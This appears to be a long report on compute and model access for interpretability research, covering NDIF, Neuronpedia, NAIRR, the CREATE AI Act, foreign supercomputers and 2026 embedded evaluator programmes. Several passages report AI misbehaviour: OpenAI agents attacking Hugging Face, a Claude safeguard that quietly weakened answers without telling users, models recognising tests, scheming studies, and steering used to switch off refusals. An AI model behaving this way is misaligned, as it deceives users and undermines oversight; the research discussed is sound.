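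Remote access through NDIF is free, but not everyone qualifies. Anyone may use NNsight on their own hardware, but NDIF says people in research or education need a US affiliation or a US collaborator to use the NSF-funded GPUs. *Remote Execution*, the documentation for a separate probing tool called lmprobe, says NDIF restricts access to users based in the United States. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the hosted models as open for public use and offers registration for a free key, without mentioning either condition.

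The more specific rule is probably the one to rely on. Under it, a researcher in Europe could gain access by working with an American colleague. It is less clear whether an American working alone, with no university or other institution, has the required affiliation.

### Browser tools and commercial services

NDIF's Workbench lets people run experiments on the hosted models from a web browser, without writing code or learning NNsight. Researchers with unusual experiments will probably still have to write them in Python.

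Neuronpedia offers a wider range of ready-made tools. Users can type a prompt and see a graph of the features that contributed to a model's answer, strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the answer changes, or search more than 50 million features and vectors. The site stores over five terabytes of activations, descriptions and related data, so users can examine many features without running a model themselves. Programs can use the same functions through an API.

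Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, released the software behind its tools in August 2026. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes an engine that can read and change a model's values at 34 types of location. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes over 40 times as much text per second as the standard Hugging Face library. One demonstration on the same model finished about seven times as fast. The higher figure measures throughput, so it matters most to a site that serves many users. Someone waiting for a single result may notice a smaller difference.

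Hosted tools often limit the size of a request. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* gave a limit of four prompts per request, each up to 256 tokens, for the SAE that Goodfire trained on Llama 3.3 70B. Testing a feature on 10,000 short examples would take 2,500 requests, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would not fit. Lin says the new engine allows Neuronpedia to raise its limits and host larger models, so the current limits may be higher.

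Goodfire launched its own commercial service, Ember, which gave users access to features in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The company called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, although Neuronpedia makes a similar claim for the API it opened in March 2024. In April 2025, Goodfire added a note saying that Ember had grown into a general-purpose platform and that the launch post described an early use of it.

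It is unclear whether outsiders can still use the original Ember service, so a researcher would need to check with Goodfire before planning a study around it. Anyone who mainly wants the features for Llama 3.3 70B can use the SAE that Goodfire released, which Neuronpedia also hosts.

| Service | What the user needs | What the user can do | Largest models listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF with NNsight | Python, an account and a US affiliation or collaborator | Read and change most internal values | Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) |
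| NDIF's Workbench | A browser | Run the experiments built into the app | Uses NDIF's hosted models |
| Neuronpedia | A browser, or code for its API | Explore features, trace circuits and steer | Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (size not listed) |
| Goodfire's Ember | Current access terms unclear | Work with features | Llama 3.3 70B at launch |

### Which experiments suit hosted access

Hosted access is most useful for experiments that need a large model briefly and return little data, such as activation patching on short prompts, steering and the logit lens. It also suits probe training, because the researcher can download one layer's activations in seconds and train the probe on a laptop.

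Researchers can also use an existing SAE with a hosted model. If they only want to see which features are active, they can download one layer's activations for a few prompts and run the SAE on their own machine. Even a 4.3 GB SAE for Llama 3.1 70B fits on a gaming GPU. Changing a feature during a run is harder because the SAE then has to run alongside the model. Uploading the 4.3 GB SAE would take a little over a minute at 60 MB per second.

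Other experiments return little data but use a lot of GPU time. Patching a long chain of reasoning at every layer and token can take hundreds of thousands of runs, even if the researcher downloads only one number from each. Bundling the runs into a session would avoid repeated queueing but would occupy the model for a long time.

NDIF's eight H200s provide 192 GPU-hours a day. If a hundred research groups shared those hours equally, each would get just under two, enough for one run of the UK AI Security Institute's lie-detection test on Kimi K2.5, which took about 1.2 GPU-hours on H100s. Many groups will use nothing on a given day, but a service of this size can't support many long projects at once.

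Remote access is a poor fit for training a full suite of SAEs. At the speed measured in the test, downloading the activations could take weeks for each site. Training on the server would avoid the download but take up GPUs that other people need. Recording as many activations as Goodfire did from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking would occupy all of NDIF's H200s for about two and a half days. eDIF had no built-in support for training SAEs remotely, and its users reported this as a limitation.

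Researchers who want to train deceptive behaviour into a model also need their own GPUs, because a shared service can't let them overwrite the weights. They could train the model elsewhere and ask a service with spare capacity to host it, but hosted access would help only with running the finished model, which needs far less memory than training it.

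## National computing programmes and what they deliver

Several governments give researchers free time on large public computers. The main US programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. NAIRR has supported hundreds of projects since 2024. The machines belong to the participating computing centres and companies. Most of the centres run theirs for long calculations rather than for keeping a model loaded while someone studies it.

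### The NAIRR pilot

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a two-year pilot in January 2024, under an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. NAIRR is an exchange rather than a supercomputer, and its partners contribute computing time, data, models, software and expertise, which researchers apply for through a central website. The partners include 14 other federal agencies and 28 private organisations, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for bids to run the permanent version. One of NAIRR's four official goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust".

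The pilot served over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. After two and a half years the total was about 900, in all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The average rose from about 22 a month in the first 18 months to about 42 a month in the following year. NSF counts over 800 research projects. The two totals probably differ because Bruch's includes educators, some of whom wanted resources for a class.

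Neither total shows how much computing a project received, or whether it was enough. NSF's announcements also don't include the number of projects that concerned interpretability. The pilot has published a list of its current projects, so someone could sort them by subject, but nobody seems to have done so. The field clearly benefits in at least one indirect way, because the hosted-model service NDIF draws on NAIRR.

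The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it running and is now making it permanent.

### How much computing the pilot had

The best estimate of the pilot's size comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. It added up the peak speeds of the six computing resources on offer in April 2024 and got 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, equal to about 5,000 H100 GPUs. According to assessments CSET cites, Meta and Microsoft had each bought over 150,000 H100s by then.

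| Resource | Hardware | Share of total speed | Limits on NAIRR projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Over 27,500 GPUs | 87.5% | Projects had to need at least 20% of the machine; due to close in October 2024 |
| Frontera | 360 GPUs, over 17,000 ordinary processors | 4.5% | Better suited to work on ordinary processors |
| Delta | Over 800 GPUs | 4% | Only part of the machine was available |
| Lonestar6, the ALCF AI Testbed and Neocortex | Over 250 GPUs on Lonestar6; specialised AI chips on the others | About 4% together | Only part of Lonestar6 was available |

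The figure of 5,000 H100s describes the whole of these machines, and NAIRR projects received only part of their time. Many of the machines were already near capacity with other scientific work. CSET estimated that the hours set aside for AI projects came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Dividing by the combined speed gives

3.2 × 10²⁴ / 3.77 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 850,000 seconds,

or about ten days of all six resources at full speed. That equals roughly 1.2 million H100-hours, which is what 135 H100s would supply if they ran all year. The estimate leaves out 750,000 hours that NAIRR had not yet assigned to a machine, so the true figure was somewhat higher. It also assumes that programs use the hardware perfectly, which they never do.

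If the first 400 teams had shared 1.2 million H100-hours equally, each would have received about 2,900, enough to run four H100s for a month. No programme divides its hours equally, and the pilot added resources after April 2024. Still, the average grant was probably closer to the four GPUs a typical academic already has than to a company's cluster.

Most of the pilot's computing speed also came from Summit, which few interpretability researchers could have used. Projects there had to require at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs. By comparison, Goodfire used 80 GPUs to record 3 billion activations from a trillion-parameter model. After Summit closed, the other five resources had an eighth of the original speed, equal to about 625 H100s. CSET has not extended its estimate to the resources that joined later, so the pilot's current capacity is unclear.

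Memory is a more useful measure than speed for this field because it determines whether a model loads at all, but CSET did not assess it. Summit's GPUs were V100s, a 2017 design, mostly with 16 GB each. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would have needed at least nine of these GPUs, but they fit on two H100s. Most interpretability software is written for GPUs, so researchers would have to adapt it for the specialised chips in the ALCF AI Testbed and Neocortex.

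### What the operations centre will pay for

In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up and run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will build a single national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, train and support users, and take over functions from the pilot.

The award does not fund research projects or the machines that researchers will use. Under NSF's call, the centre also cannot run competitions to choose and fund new resources. It may operate supporting hardware and services, which might include a web portal but probably not a rack of GPUs for hosting models. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

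The award averages $7 million a year, most of which will presumably go on staff. Spending on staff could help interpretability researchers, because running large models takes engineering skill as well as GPUs. A support team that knew how to load a trillion-parameter model across several servers and give researchers access to its activations would save each research group weeks of work. Whether the centre will hire people with that skill is unknown. It has to serve medicine, materials science and every other field that uses AI, and few users in those fields need to change activations.

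NSF requires the centre to convene a forum of NAIRR users, who will elect its chair and board. Interpretability researchers could use the forum to request a permanently loaded model, more disk space or longer jobs, although they would be a small minority of the members.

New machines may come from a separate programme, the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, for which NSF announced $100 million in August 2026. States, universities, companies and philanthropies will work together in the hubs to expand access to computing, and the operations centre will coordinate with the hubs. The programme's stated purpose is scientific discovery across disciplines, so its effect on AI safety research will depend on what each region proposes.

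### The CREATE AI Act

NAIRR currently depends on decisions by NSF and the White House. Members of Congress have tried since July 2023 to establish it in law through the CREATE AI Act. In the last Congress, the bill got no further than the Senate Commerce Committee, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. This Congress has two versions of the bill, and a much larger draft includes similar text.

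Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 2385 in March 2025. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte told the committee that as computing needs grow, advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies".

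The House Science Committee replaced the text of the CREATE AI Act before approving it. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* describes the replacement as making "conforming and technical changes", but the new text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), omits two rules that matter a good deal to safety researchers. The original bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have required NAIRR to give "a significant percentage" of its yearly computing to projects mainly about safety, security, privacy, ethics, trustworthiness or other topics in the public interest. It would also have given these projects priority when demand exceeded supply.

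Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (S. 4441) on 29 April 2026. The bill would place an office inside NSF to run NAIRR and draw up its budget. It is shorter than the original House bill and, like that bill, sets aside no share for safety.

Obernolte also included NAIRR in a discussion draft with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps most of the original House text, including a safety share. It would also override many state AI laws and set rules for developers of the most advanced models. Those measures are much more contentious than sharing computing resources, and they could keep the whole bill, including the NAIRR provisions, from passing.

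| | Original House bill, March 2025 | House committee text, June 2026 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must NSF establish NAIRR? | Yes, within a year | Only if it finds the pilot successful | Yes, within a year | Yes, within a year |
| Sum authorised for NAIRR | None | None | None | None |
| Private contributions | Cash, services and property | In kind | In kind | Cash, services and property |
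| Computing reserved for safety and other public-interest topics | "A significant percentage" | None | None | "A significant percentage" |
| Structured access to AI models through an API | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |

The lost safety share might have helped interpretability less than its wording suggests. None of the texts defines "significant", and the last item on the list of qualifying topics covers any project shown to be in the public interest, so a hospital studying cancer scans could have claimed the same priority as researchers looking for deception in a language model.

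The API requirement is just as loose. "Structured access" could mean a service like NDIF, which lets researchers read and change activations, but an ordinary service that returns only text might also qualify.

#### Who would pay

No version of the bill specifies a funding amount. MeriTalk reports that funding under the House bill would come from agency and industry donations instead of new appropriations, but the original text is less definite. It let NAIRR accept private donations but also made the resources it offers "subject to the availability of appropriations". The committee's version lets federal agencies contribute resources or money where practicable. All versions allow NAIRR to charge fees as long as it keeps a free tier.

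On the same day, the committee approved a bill for the government's AI standards centre that does specify an amount, $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill would only authorise that spending, because Congress decides the actual amount each year. For 2026, Congress gave the centre up to $10 million. The committee also added explainability and interpretability research to the bill, which may be the more direct federal support for the field.

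Relying on contributions affects what researchers get as well as how much. Partners, which include OpenAI, choose what to offer, and NAIRR counts licensed tools and AI models as resources along with GPUs. Credits for a closed model's API would help someone who studies the model's answers but would be of very little use to an interpretability researcher.

#### Where the bills stand

Neither bill appears to have had a vote in the full House or Senate. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) lists the June committee vote as the last action on the House bill, and AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill after its introduction. The House left in September and was not due back until after the November elections, McDaniel reported for NPR in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026). If the bills do not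 pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

NAIRR would survive if the act failed, because NSF made the San Diego award without it and the money runs for five years. A law would make it harder for a later administration to close the programme and would fix who may use it. The House committee's version offers weaker protection, because it would require NSF to establish NAIRR only if the agency's director judged the pilot a success, and it sets no test for success. NSF has already said that the pilot demonstrated demand and impact, so this condition would probably not stop the present leadership from establishing NAIRR.

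### Britain, the European Union and Canada

Some public machines elsewhere are much larger than anything CSET counted. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips. Each chip combines a CPU with a GPU similar to an H100 and has 96 GB of fast memory. The UK AI Security Institute used Isambard-AI to test its lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5.

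Kimi K3 needs about 1,680 GB of memory at 4 bits, including the 20% allowance for running it. That takes 18 GH200 chips, or five of Isambard's four-chip servers. Keeping one copy of K3 loaded all year would occupy less than 0.4% of the machine. A country with a cluster like this has enough hardware to host the largest open model, so whether anyone can do so depends on its rules.

When the British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the Isambard-AI supercomputer. That is a stronger commitment to safety research than anything in the current American bills, but it benefits a government body. University researchers studying the same models have to compete with applicants from other fields for time on the machine.

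The European Union and its partner countries buy supercomputers jointly through EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 GH200 chips. Researchers in participating countries can apply for computing time, and awards under the standard calls have lasted a year. EuroHPC has also created AI factories, which combine access to its machines with training and technical help. These are intended mainly for start-ups and small companies, so an academic interpretability group may do better to apply through the scientific calls.

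Canada announced C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024. That December, the government planned to spend up to C$1 billion on public machines, up to C$700 million to encourage commercial data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing time. Up to half the money was for companies. None of it was specifically for safety research, although Canada set up a separate AI safety institute at about the same time.

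### One application, step by step

The following example is invented, but most of its numbers come from real projects. A doctoral student at an American university wants to know whether Kimi K2 represents internally that it is being tested. A study of K2 on a single workstation showed that the model's trillion parameters fit on four H200 GPUs at 4 bits. The student plans 200 patching experiments of ten minutes each and expects most results to change the experiments that follow.

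1. **Eligibility.** The student qualifies under any version of the CREATE AI Act, as someone based in the United States and affiliated with a university. Staff at American non-profits also qualify. A researcher working alone does not, unless NSF and the White House science office add a category for such people. The Great American AI Act draft would admit private companies less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees, so an independent researcher might qualify by forming one.
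2. **Choosing a machine.** The student needs four GPUs with enough memory for the model, connected in one server. A resource that offers thousands of older GPUs is no substitute.
3. **Asking for hours.** The experiments need 200 × 10 minutes × 4 GPUs, or about 133 GPU-hours. Keeping the model loaded for six weeks would take 4,032. The GPUs would sit idle for 97% of that time, and a reviewer would have good reason to refuse. The student asks for 200 hours.
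4. **Preparing the files.** The weights take 500 GB. The student copies them to the centre's disk, along with the software, and checks that the storage quota leaves room for the results.
5. **Running the experiments.** Each job waits in a queue, loads the model, runs and ends. Reading 500 GB at 2 GB per second takes about four minutes, so 200 separate jobs use about 190 GPU-hours and stay within the grant.

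Long queues are a problem for researchers who run experiments in sequence. If each job queues for two days, as some academics reported in the 2024 hardware survey, a student who runs 200 experiments as separate jobs, one after another, spends 400 days waiting. Putting 20 experiments in each job cuts the total wait to 20 days, but the student then has to choose all 20 before seeing the result of the first.

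Waits on national machines may be shorter than that, particularly for a job that needs only four GPUs. But even a two-hour wait would limit the student to a few rounds a day, while a model kept loaded would allow dozens. The hours granted don't show this difference, because both ways of working can produce the same 200 results.

### Batch queues and interactive study

Most supercomputing centres run batch queues to keep expensive machines busy. A user submits a script specifying how many GPUs the job needs and for how long. The scheduler, a program that assigns the machine's time, starts the job when enough GPUs are free and stops it when the time runs out. The GPUs then go to the next job, and a user who wants to keep working with the same model has to load it from disk again in a later job. A climate simulation or a training run loses little from this, since nobody needs to make decisions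 while it runs.

Interpretability projects vary a lot in how well they fit. The table uses figures from projects in earlier sections, together with the student's example.

| Work | GPUs and running time | Fit with a batch queue |
|---|---|---|
| Testing lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5 | 16 GPUs, under 5 minutes | Good |
| Recording 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking | 80 GPUs, 6 hours | Good, once the software works |
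| Training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B | 8 GPUs, 17 hours | Good |
| Recording the activations of reasoning models | 3 GPUs for the larger models, weeks to months | Possible if the job can stop and resume |
| Exploring a model by patching, one result at a time | 4 GPUs, mostly idle for weeks | Poor |
| Hosting a model for many users | Continuous | Usually impossible without dedicated GPUs |

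Short allocations therefore suit much of the field. Researchers can record activations and train probes or SAEs in jobs of a few minutes to a day, and a national machine can supply 80 GPUs for an evening, more than any single group would buy. Some of the most expensive work described in earlier sections is also the best suited to a batch queue. Many researchers already develop experiments on a small model at their desk and submit the large run only when the code works.

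This works less well when the large model behaves differently from the small one. A researcher who finds something unexpected in a trillion-parameter model needs to investigate it in that model, and can't prepare every follow-up experiment in advance. Researchers can't anticipate every bug either. If a job crashes after three minutes because the software put an activation on the wrong GPU, the researcher has to correct one line and join the queue again.

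Time limits are easier to work around than queues. Someone who needs to record a model's reasoning for a month can save progress regularly and submit the next job when the last one ends. This takes extra programming, and each new job has to wait in the queue again. A hosted service can't work this way without going offline between jobs, as the European pilot of NDIF's software found at Erlangen.

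A lack of storage can stop a project that has plenty of GPU time. CSET found that NAIRR granted resources in GPU hours or node hours (a node is one server, which may hold several GPUs), and neither unit covers disk space. A group could receive enough GPU time for a recording like Goodfire's, which filled 33 TB in six hours, and have nowhere to store the output.

Computing centres can adapt without buying anything. Some reserve a few GPUs for interactive sessions, and a centre could lend a server to one group for a fortnight or keep a popular model loaded for everyone. Sharing a loaded model wastes the least GPU time, but it is the hardest option to fit into a system that gives each project its own allocation of hours.

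### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

A sceptic might argue that more public computing is the wrong remedy. In CSET's 2022 survey, AI researchers were more likely to spend a bigger budget on people first than on computing. NAIRR provides computing but doesn't pay students' salaries. Free GPU hours also do little for researchers who have lost their grants, and Government Executive reports that NSF has cancelled a large number of grants since April 2025, including some on AI.

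The argument is strong for groups that can already run the models they study, but weaker for groups working on models above 100 billion parameters. The latter need both a skilled engineer and a large server, and a salary doesn't buy the server. The argument still suggests that hours on a large cluster should come with people who can help researchers use them, which is roughly what the operations centre will fund.

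Others would make better use of existing machines. In a Newsweek opinion column, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) proposes using public money to help institutions pool their computing. A university might lend its GPUs when they are free and receive time, funding or a share of the results in return. The column is about training and testing models, much of it for medicine, and gives no estimate of spare capacity. Pooling would help with the batch jobs in the table, but not with work that needs a model to stay loaded, since the owner could want the GPUs back at any time.

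A few permanently hosted models might help interpretability researchers more than a general increase in GPU-hours. Running Kimi K3 on twelve H200s all year would use about 105,000 GPU-hours, roughly 9% of the computing that CSET estimated the pilot had set aside for AI projects in 2024. That would be excessive for one group, but a hundred groups sharing the model would use about 1,050 GPU-hours each, well under the 2,900 that each of the pilot's first 400 teams would have received from an equal split.

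The hardware for this would be a small purchase for a government. The University of Utah paid about $215,000 for each of its eight-GPU servers, and K3 needs two such servers with H200s. Even at twice Utah's price, the two would cost less than $900,000, or about 2.5% of what NSF is spending on the operations centre. Electricity and engineers would add to the cost every year, and NSF would need to replace the servers as models grew.

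Demand for a hosted K3 is the main uncertainty. Participants in the European pilot had free access to a 70-billion-parameter model but mostly used smaller ones. If researchers mostly chose smaller models over K3 too, twelve GPUs that could have served a hundred ordinary projects would sit idle. NSF could measure demand cheaply by having a NAIRR partner host one very large model for six months and counting its users.

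## Closed models, where access depends on the developer

Outside researchers can't patch activations in OpenAI's leading GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, however many GPUs they have, because they don't have the weights. They use these models through a service that returns text, and any further access depends on what the developer agrees to.

### Why text output supports so few conclusions

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers can and can't conclude from such a service. It uses "closed model" to mean the whole system, which takes in text, processes it through a hidden procedure and outputs text. The paper focuses on research that draws conclusions about how a model will behave in future, and its argument rests on three premises.

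A finding about a model is useful only if the name still refers to the same model later. Developers often update their products, sometimes without an announcement. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so the models may only have changed their default answer. In either case, a researcher relying on the March result would have been wrong about the June versions. Developers also retire old versions, so nobody can now repeat the test on either version of GPT-3.5.

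Second, a researcher has to know that the behaviour comes from the language model. A commercial product may add hidden instructions, web search, filters or a calculator, so a good arithmetic score may come from the calculator. In 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the system would detect certain requests about developing advanced language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. A researcher who got a poor answer to such a request could not have known whether the model lacked the skill or the safeguard had weakened the answer. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible (Zeff, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

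The third premise is that text leaves out information researchers need. Suppose a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the physical situation, Michaelov and colleagues would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which is unusual but possible, and "water", which is impossible. The model's most likely answer doesn't show how these probabilities compare. Asking the model to state them doesn't help, because it can't determine them from its own output. Some services return the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, but the team knows of no current closed model that returns them for tokens the researcher chooses, or that provides any internal values.

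The table gives the paper's verdicts, slightly reworded.

| What the researcher wants to do | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Find a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure what a model does | Only if the developer fixes the version | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the product | Yes |
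| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if the developer also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal values | No | Sometimes |

Studying the effects of training may also require the training data, checkpoints saved during training, or several training runs of the same model. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM come with much of this, but most open-weight models don't.

For interpretability, the argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, because patching is impossible through a service that returns only text. The first two premises matter more to people who try to explain a closed model from its answers. All three describe how companies sell access today. A developer could freeze one version, run it without the extra components and return activations while keeping the weights secret, so the argument counts against text-only services more than against secret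 weights.

### Are closed models worth using anyway?

Some researchers choose closed models because they are more capable. Michaelov and colleagues reply that closed models can't reliably support comparisons between models, including claims that they are more capable, so nobody should choose one on its reported scores alone. This goes a little too far for tasks with checkable answers. If a closed model solves a problem that every open one fails, the solution proves that the system can do it, as the paper's own table allows. But for safety research, such a result shows only that a behaviour exists. A researcher who catches a closed model lying still can't look for the mechanism.

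The capability argument for closed models also holds only briefly, because the best open models are about four months behind. A researcher interested in an ability rather than a particular product can often wait for an open model that has it. Waiting doesn't help researchers studying the product itself. The paper accepts closed models for studies of how deployed systems affect people, since those are the systems people use.

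Closed models are also cheaper and easier to run. The counterargument is that an easy experiment is of little use if its results are unreliable, and that free software, cheap commercial hosting and services such as NDIF have made open models easier to use. This argument is good for a model with 70 billion parameters but weaker for the very largest models, which NDIF didn't have the memory to host in mid-2026.

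### Structured access and the developers' objections

Structured access means letting outsiders run controlled experiments on a model's internals without giving them the weights. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, credits the proposal for such an interface to Bucknall and Trager, who studied in 2023 what access outside researchers need. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that access to weights, activations and gradients lets auditors examine a model much more closely than querying it does, and that developers can limit the risks by technical, physical and legal means. An interface like NDIF's is the technical means, and a secure room at the company is the physical one.

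Developers have four main worries about this, and remote execution deals with some much better than others.

#### Theft of the weights

Bau proposes forbidding extraction by contract and capping how much data can leave the server. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter. If the host limited downloads to 10 GB a day across all users, copying the model would take at least 200 days, even for someone using the entire allowance.

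A thief might also try to calculate the weights from activations. If part of a layer computes y = Wx, where x and y each have n values, the thief could solve for W by setting x to n different known inputs and saving each y. But those outputs contain n × n numbers, as many as W itself, so the cap slows this attack just as much. Rounding the stolen weights to 4 bits would cut the time to 50 days, which is still long enough that a watchful host should notice.

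The cap also restricts honest users. Bau expects researchers to do all legitimate work with very small downloads, and they can for patching. But the activations for probes at every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model take 13 GB, more than the daily allowance in this example, so researchers would have to train those probes on the server.

#### Trade secrets

Remote execution is least effective at answering the objection that access would reveal a model's architecture. A researcher who wants to change layer 20 has to know that the layer exists, and NNsight shows users an outline of the whole model. Leading developers generally keep even the parameter count secret. A company could instead offer a few unnamed points for recording activations, which would be enough for many probes but not for tracing a circuit.

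Bau suggests that neutral hosts, with no product of their own to sell, could protect the secrets of both developers and the companies that customise their models. This helps when the two sides distrust each other, but the developer has to give its weights to another organisation, where they could also be stolen.

#### Misuse

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Bau cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people used to make child sexual abuse material after its release. Structured access is clearly safer in this respect, because the host can monitor how people use the model, block a user or withdraw the model.

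Hosted access that lets researchers change a model's activations is riskier than a chat service. Researchers may be able to switch off the model's refusals, and some safety studies look for the features that control them. The host would have to vet its users or check what the altered model writes.

#### Cost

Sharing one loaded copy saves researchers money, but the developer or a public funder still has to pay for it. Running twelve H200s for a year, about enough to host Kimi K3, would cost around $195,000 at the 2024 price for reserved A100s. H200s cost more and a closed model may be larger, but a leading AI company could afford several times that sum. The demand on its engineers' time is probably a more serious objection, because they would have to build a secure version of the software and answer users' questions.

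None of the four objections rules out structured access, though trade secrets would limit what it could include. In 2026, Michaelov and colleagues still knew of no closed model whose internal states outsiders could get. Developers instead gave physical access to a few selected people.

### The embedded assessors of 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this for three reasons. Outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release, although a model can do harm inside the company long before then. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Finally, a model can recognise that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, which makes its good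 behaviour weaker evidence.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic hopes that evaluators who see this material will give the public reasoned conclusions instead.

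The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

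The announced terms don't mention activations. Access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors may well include some interpretability tools, but the job is to assess risk rather than to study how the model works. The architecture category could also be a problem for a mechanistic finding, since describing a circuit usually requires naming the layers and components involved.

METR has already disagreed with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review, a much broader power than it has under the October terms. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's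 findings depended on the missing material.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

#### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, though the details vary a good deal.

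Goodfire is the only one whose announced job is to analyse model internals. It will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to help monitor and debug training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience for this work is its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since the most direct outside look at an OpenAI model's internals is mainly for OpenAI's benefit.

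Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so in use at the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The team gets models, saved stages of training, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The team can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

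In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. METR can generate new outputs from versions of the model saved during the run and read records of what the model did. It sets its own priorities within the agreed scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can read raw chains of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. These reveal more than the edited answers customers see, but a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind it. OpenAI pays for the computing and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce, and must approve each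 member of staff. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though an OpenAI oversight committee will receive the full report.

| Assessor and host | Are activations included? | What the assessor publishes | What the developer can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not mentioned | Its own risk assessments | Material in narrow categories, including model architecture |
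| Goodfire at OpenAI | Yes, "model internals" | Some findings as the work goes on | Confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Not mentioned | Two reports | Confidential information and unconfirmed statements by employees |
| METR at OpenAI | Not mentioned | Its own findings | Confidential information |
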